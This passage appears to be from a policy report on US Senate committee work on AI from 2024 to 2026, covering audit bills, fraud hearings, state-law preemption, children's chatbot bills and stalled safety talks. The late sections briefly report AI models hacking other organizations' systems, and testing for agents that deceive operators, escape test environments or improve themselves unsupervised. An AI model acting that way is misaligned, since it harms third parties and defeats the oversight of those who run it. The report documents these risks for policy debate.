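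Most of Cruz's amendments failed, though accounts differ on how many passed. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that at least one did, requiring the White House to tell agencies that their AI policies should not include guidance that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that several passed, including one against federal guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way." IT Brew (2024) reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had taken part in the second Insight Forum, wrote that Cruz's amendment would gut Biden's order and any future federal action on AI.

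FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) reported that Cruz also said he would oppose the bills on the floor unless their sponsors changed them. His objection would rule out passage by unanimous consent, which could badly hurt the bills' chances with so few working days left.

### The VET AI Act

In July 2024, Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI (VET AI) Act. It matched the testimony his subcommittee had heard in 2023 more closely than most bills did. Hickenlooper wanted better assurance than companies' own word that their AI systems worked and were safe, according to Axios' *Hickenlooper to roll out AI auditing bill* (2024).

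The bill directed NIST to work with other agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups on detailed guidelines for independent evaluators. An AI company could then ask an evaluator to verify how it had developed and tested a system. If a company said it had tested its applicant-ranking software for bias, for example, an evaluator could use the guidelines to examine how it had run those tests and whether the results supported the claim. Capito stressed in *Capito, Hickenlooper Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Create Guidelines for Third-Party Audits*, from her office, that the scheme would be voluntary.

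Several elements of Hickenlooper's bill match the 2023 hearing. Krishnan had asked for independent auditors and for NIST standards they could apply. Hickenlooper had built his early AI work on NIST's framework. The 2025 version of the bill defines developers and deployers separately, a distinction Espinel had urged. But these matches do not prove that the hearing led to the bill. Hickenlooper did not credit any hearing in his statement to Axios at the launch, and outside audits were already a common idea. Altman had proposed them to the Judiciary technology subcommittee in May 2023. Krishnan had also asked for much more. He wanted documentation and testing to be compulsory, and the bill provided for auditors without requiring either.

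Axios expected this light approach to appeal to Republicans but noted that the work would strain NIST, which was already short of resources. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, but it got no further before the Congress ended in January 2025. Hickenlooper and Capito reintroduced it on July 31, 2025, exactly a year after the markup, and the Senate sent it back to the Commerce Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

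The new version would also create an advisory committee of up to 20 people to recommend qualifications for evaluators and ways to accredit them. Young and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, became cosponsors in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*. The page lists no roll-call votes on the bill.

### The fraud hearing of November 2024

The consumer protection subcommittee held its second AI hearing on November 19, 2024, two weeks after Republicans won the presidency and the Senate. Hickenlooper had about six weeks left as chair. He listed five AI bills, including his own, and hoped that Congress would pass them "in the coming weeks." Eight senators attended at some point, but few were at the table when questions began, so Hickenlooper promised the witnesses he would make sure others saw the recording.

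Blackburn cited FTC figures showing that scams had cost Americans $10 billion in a year, up by $1 billion, and said AI was driving the increase. The hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), contains little proof that AI was the cause. Justin Brookman of the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports said the FTC had received about 854,000 reports of imposter scams in 2023, with losses of $2.7 billion. Neither senators nor witnesses could say how much of the money went to criminals using AI.

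The evidence that AI made fraud easier was stronger. Brookman cited research in which generative AI cut the cost of a personalized scam message from $4.60 to 12 cents. Hany Farid, a University of California, Berkeley, professor who specializes in detecting faked media, described a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. He also cited a study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's 80 percent of the time. One Consumer Reports member with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work had fallen for a call in what sounded like his nephew's voice.

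Farid thought existing law should be enough to combat fraud if the authorities had the resources and platforms did more. Brookman wanted Congress to strengthen the FTC, which had 1,292 employees, down from 1,746 in 1979. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling had also prevented the agency, in many cases, from recovering the money that scammers took. Brookman called for new duties on companies whose products lend themselves to fraud. For example, a voice-cloning service could require speakers to read a set script to show that they agreed to the cloning. Many services had few or no such protections.

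Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that sells content provenance technology, asked Congress to fund research and public education on provenance. He admitted that the technology would work well only if browsers, phones and platforms adopted it widely. Brookman supported labels too, but expected criminals to strip them out or use tools that did not add them. Farid's simplest advice, which needed no action from Congress, was that families agree on a code word for emergencies. That might have helped the family in Pierce County during the call.

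### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The fourth witness, Dorota Mani, testified that boys at her 14-year-old daughter's high school had used AI to make sexually explicit images of her daughter and other girls. Mani said the school imposed little punishment and repeatedly gave the lack of state and federal laws as its excuse. She thanked the committee for approving the TAKE IT DOWN Act in July and urged the Senate to pass it.

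Cruz and Klobuchar had written the bill, which would punish people who publish intimate images without consent and require online platforms to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on December 3, two weeks after Mani testified, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it in May.

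The subcommittee played only a small part. Klobuchar was a member in that Congress but Cruz was not, and the full committee had approved the bill before the subcommittee heard any testimony about it. Hickenlooper gave Mani a public platform at a useful moment, but nobody opposed the bill, and there is no sign that her appearance changed any votes.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also fit Cruz's view of regulation, while the VET AI Act did not. At the July privacy hearing he had called for "appropriate and targeted responses" to specific harms and offered his own bill as an example. It punished one kind of conduct and gave platforms one clear duty, and victims of that conduct could explain to senators why the bill mattered. The benefits of independent evaluation were harder to show because they would largely be failures that never happened. From January 2025, Cruz, who had sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN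 Act and threatened to oppose the VET AI Act, had the main say over which bills got a markup.

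## The Commerce Committee under Cruz and the dispute over who should oversee AI, 2025 and 2026

Cruz became chair of the full committee in January 2025 and treated AI policy mainly as a race with China. At a hearing on May 8 he questioned Sam Altman, Microsoft's Brad Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Two years earlier, Altman had asked the Judiciary technology subcommittee for an agency to license AI above a certain level of capability. Cruz now asked him what would happen if the United States followed Europe and made companies get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous." That did not flatly contradict his narrower 2023 proposal, but Altman, the best-known advocate of licensing, now sounded much closer to Cruz, who had attacked the idea in his 2023 statement.

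### Cruz's program

On September 10, 2025, Cruz released a framework for AI legislation at a hearing on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), he had five aims: to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and give entrepreneurs more freedom; to protect speech from government censorship; to prevent a patchwork of conflicting state rules; to stop criminals from using AI to defraud people, especially the elderly; and to defend human dignity, partly by reviving bioethics in federal policy. His first bill under the framework did not address AI fraud, the subject of a hearing the consumer protection subcommittee had held ten months earlier.

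That bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let a company that develops or uses AI ask the government to waive or modify a federal regulation that stands in its way, which the government could do for two years. In return, the company would sign an agreement making it responsible for reducing risks to health or to consumers. Cruz told the hearing that "conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." He said the arrangement was "not a free pass," because judges were already applying consumer protection, contract, negligence and copyright law to AI.

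The SANDBOX Act makes most sense where an old rule blocks a useful product for no good reason, which can happen when officials wrote the rule with only human operators in mind. Most witnesses before the consumer protection subcommittee in 2023 had complained that rules for AI were missing, and the act would do little about that. A waiver also removes whatever protection the rule gave, so the results would depend heavily on how well officials wrote and enforced each agreement.

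Democrats at the hearing accepted parts of the Action Plan. Cantwell praised its attention to standards, education and exports, and called for a "tech-NATO" of allies using American technology. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin objected that the administration was praising AI while cutting the research behind it. By her count, it had canceled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in health research grants.

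Ted Budd of North Carolina chaired that hearing in another Commerce panel, the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness. Blackburn and Hickenlooper, who were also members, both spoke. Budd held another AI hearing on March 3, 2026, on how AI was improving safety, productivity and health care. Three of the four witnesses worked for companies that sell AI, industrial software or robots, and the fourth was a researcher at the Brookings Institution. In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026), Cruz acknowledged risks to workers and children and called for "a clear balance."

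### The vote on state AI laws

Cruz's third aim had already failed once. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This was preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, but with no federal AI law to replace the state laws. The Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority only if its provisions concerned the budget, so Cruz made the ban a funding condition. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive a share of $500 million in new broadband funding.

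Supporters argued that a startup cannot comply with fifty sets of rules and that Chinese companies do not have to. Opponents, who included many Republican state officials, replied that Congress had passed almost no AI laws of its own, so the moratorium would leave people with less protection.

Blackburn had reason to worry about the moratorium because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics thought this condition could make the exemption meaningless. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying that Congress should not block the states until it had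 passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy framework.

Blackburn then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against. The margin exaggerates opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, and other senators who liked the moratorium had no reason to be on the losing side. Blackburn's change of mind mattered a great deal because it broke the compromise that might have held Republicans together. Its effect owed little to her chairmanship, since any Republican senator in a closely divided chamber could have done the same.

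### Blackburn's two subcommittees

Four weeks after the vote, Blackburn held a hearing on data privacy in the Judiciary technology subcommittee, although privacy is one of the consumer protection subcommittee's subjects. She chaired both subcommittees in the 119th Congress; the two had competed over AI in 2023. The consumer protection subcommittee does not appear to have held an AI hearing under her.

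Blackburn said at the July 30 hearing that Americans deserved to know when and how AI systems used their data. She also complained about the patchwork of state privacy laws, much as Cruz complained about state AI laws. But she wanted a strong national standard to replace state laws, while the moratorium would have suspended them before one was in place. Only three senators attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Protecting the Virtual You* (2026).

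Kate Goodloe testified for BSA, the software trade group that had also supplied a witness for the 2023 transparency hearing. She said that a federal law should distinguish between controllers, the companies that decide why and how to collect someone's data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. For example, an online clothes shop is a controller, and the firm that tracks its deliveries is a processor. Goodloe said that all twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws made this distinction. BSA had asked for a similar one between developers and deployers of AI.

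Klobuchar, the ranking member, agreed that the patchwork was a problem but blamed companies for it. She said many businesses that now complained about state laws had lobbied against a federal one. She also pointed out that Meta had earned $68 from an American's data in one quarter, compared with $23 from a European user with stronger privacy protections. Privacy law probably explains only part of the gap, since advertisers also pay more to reach richer customers.

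### Bills on children and chatbots

The full committee made its clearest move toward regulating AI products in a markup held no later than early August 2026. The votes below come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz, Schatz, Schiff, Curtis | Give parents control over children's use of chatbots | Voice vote |
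| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey | Ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit what chatbots retain about them | Voice vote |
| Children's AI Toy Safety Act | Duckworth, Murkowski | Order a study of injury risks and a joint plan from two agencies | Voice vote |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blackburn, Blumenthal | Set safeguards for online platforms that minors use | Voice vote |
| SCREEN Act | Lee, Banks, Curtis | Make pornography sites identify and block minors | 15–13, revote needed |

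Under Cruz's own bill, a teenager would need a parent's consent to open a chatbot account, and the account would start with the most protective settings. AI companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. If a child seemed suicidal, the company would have to point the child to crisis services and notify the parents if the account was linked to a family account.

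The bills would place real duties on AI companies, though they came from a chair who had called guardrails regulation in disguise. Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, they offer narrow remedies for specific harms. None of them provides for an outsider to evaluate a model before its release. Parents who had campaigned for the bills were in the room.

The committee split by party on the SCREEN Act. All 15 Republicans voted for it, but the committee needed to vote again because too few senators had attended in person. The committee approved the other four bills more easily, by voice vote. The Kids Online Safety Act also had 75 cosponsors, though wide support had not been enough to make it law in 2024. Any of the five bills that Congress does not enact will lapse on January 3, 2027.

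### The Cruz-Klobuchar talks

By September 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked into other organizations' systems, including government websites. Cruz was negotiating a safety bill with Klobuchar. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce one within a week.

The proposals went well beyond anything Cruz had supported before. Senators were debating a "duty of care" for AI developers, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington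 block unsafe models* (2026). This looks like a trade in which Republicans would get the preemption they had lost in a 99 to 1 vote and Democrats would get enforceable federal rules, which was roughly the order of business Blackburn had demanded.

The talks soon ran into trouble. Cantwell aired her concerns on X before anyone had introduced a bill. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators differed over how far the legislation should go. By September 16, the chance to act before the midterm elections was almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

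On September 29, both negotiators said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that they had no agreement. He said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. Even a bill that the committee approved then would have to pass both chambers by January 3. If the talks resume next year, someone else will have to lead for the Democrats, because Klobuchar is leaving to govern Minnesota.

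The White House offered a different approach on the day the talks stalled. AI executives signed a commitment to safety values and to "layers of controls and audits." Trump called the commitment "morally binding." It left each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Trump and most Republicans feared that binding rules would slow American companies in the race with China. Cruz no longer fully agreed. In 2024 he had threatened to oppose bills that included voluntary guidelines for independent evaluators, but according to Roll Call, he now wanted "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, as long as a federal standard also dealt with state laws.

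### Hawley's hearing and Cantwell's framework

The next day, a Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on AI agents that hack other systems. The subcommittee was responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

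Hawley compared AI agents to any other product and said their developers should pay if a reckless design shuts down a hospital or a bank. His planned bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, fellow Republicans, stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, thought Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

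Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that existing law could already address some harms from AI, through state injury law and the FTC's powers. He considered criminal law a poorer fit because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a requirement written for people. Ohm also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, wanted mandatory evaluations while companies are still developing a model and using it internally, because testing only before public release would miss accidents inside the company.

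Blumenthal used the hearing to promote a bill by Hawley that he had cosponsored. It would create a program in the Department of Energy where experts would test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill for at least two weeks.

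Cantwell preferred to build on NIST. On October 7 she published a framework with six principles, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). NIST would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. Government and independent experts would test the models continually. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

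A committee aide told Roll Call that government specialists could check whether a model helps someone design a biological or nuclear weapon, since that may require national security expertise. The aide said outside testers could check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Companies would also have to publish the risks they had found and report serious incidents, including any in which a model improved itself or other models unsafely without human instruction.

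This was a major change from Cantwell's position in early 2026, when she cosponsored a bill by Todd Young under which NIST's AI center would have developed voluntary testing standards. Her new plan, in which auditors would decide whether a model met the standards, was close to the licensing that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in 2023. It addresses the risk that a company will drop voluntary commitments when a rival gets ahead. But NIST has no experience imposing penalties, and the framework did not specify who would stop a company that released a model without passing. The aide said that penalties could be civil or criminal and that the details would come with the bill. Cantwell was not part of the negotiations on an AI bill that Thune, the majority leader, said he was working on.

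### Where the Democrats would put AI

Democrats won both chambers in November and began to argue about how to organize the work. On November 19, Senator Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and to Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, and asked each for a plan for the first day of the new Congress (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). His list began with independent evaluation, the subject of his VET AI Act, and went as far as considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also suggested a select committee, which he thought would keep a "constant spotlight" on AI and hoped would help make Democrats the party that Americans trust on the issue.

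Luján had made a more bipartisan case in September, as Keith reported. He argued that Congress needed a dedicated institution because its laws and oversight structures were not keeping up with AI.

Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee that would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan bills (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters until Congress closed it in 1995. He argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate and that the Senate moves "like a glacier" compared with the risks.

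The effect of a new AI committee would depend heavily on whether it could send bills to the floor. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can do so, while its Special Committee on Aging can only study and investigate. Without that power, an AI committee could hold regular public hearings and build up expert staff, which would answer one complaint about Schumer's closed forums, but it would still have to pass its proposals to Commerce, Judiciary and other committees. With that power, it could write one bill covering testing, liability and privacy, but the chairs of those committees would have to give up some authority. A joint committee could help with the different ways the House and Senate divide the subject. However, joint committees usually cannot report bills, and both chambers would have to agree to create one.

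Keeping AI in the existing committees would avoid a fight over jurisdiction at the start of a two-year Congress. Those committees can already report bills and know the agencies that would enforce them. Many questions about AI also involve other subjects, such as export law or banking, and Congress would still need expertise in those subjects if it created a select committee. According to the tracker by Hendrix and Jackson, the Senate Banking Committee arranged a December 3 hearing on Nvidia and export controls, while three House committees planned their own interview with the company's chief executive. The weakness of the existing system is that it failed to produce a general AI law in three years.

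Schumer beat Van Hollen 38 to 12 in a secret ballot on December 1, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The result favors the existing committees but does not rule out a new one. Schumer's spokesperson had told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda for January. Cantwell, who led the full committee until 2025, is the most likely to chair it. The Judiciary technology subcommittee will lose both of its current leaders, Blackburn and Klobuchar. Hickenlooper could lead the consumer protection subcommittee again.
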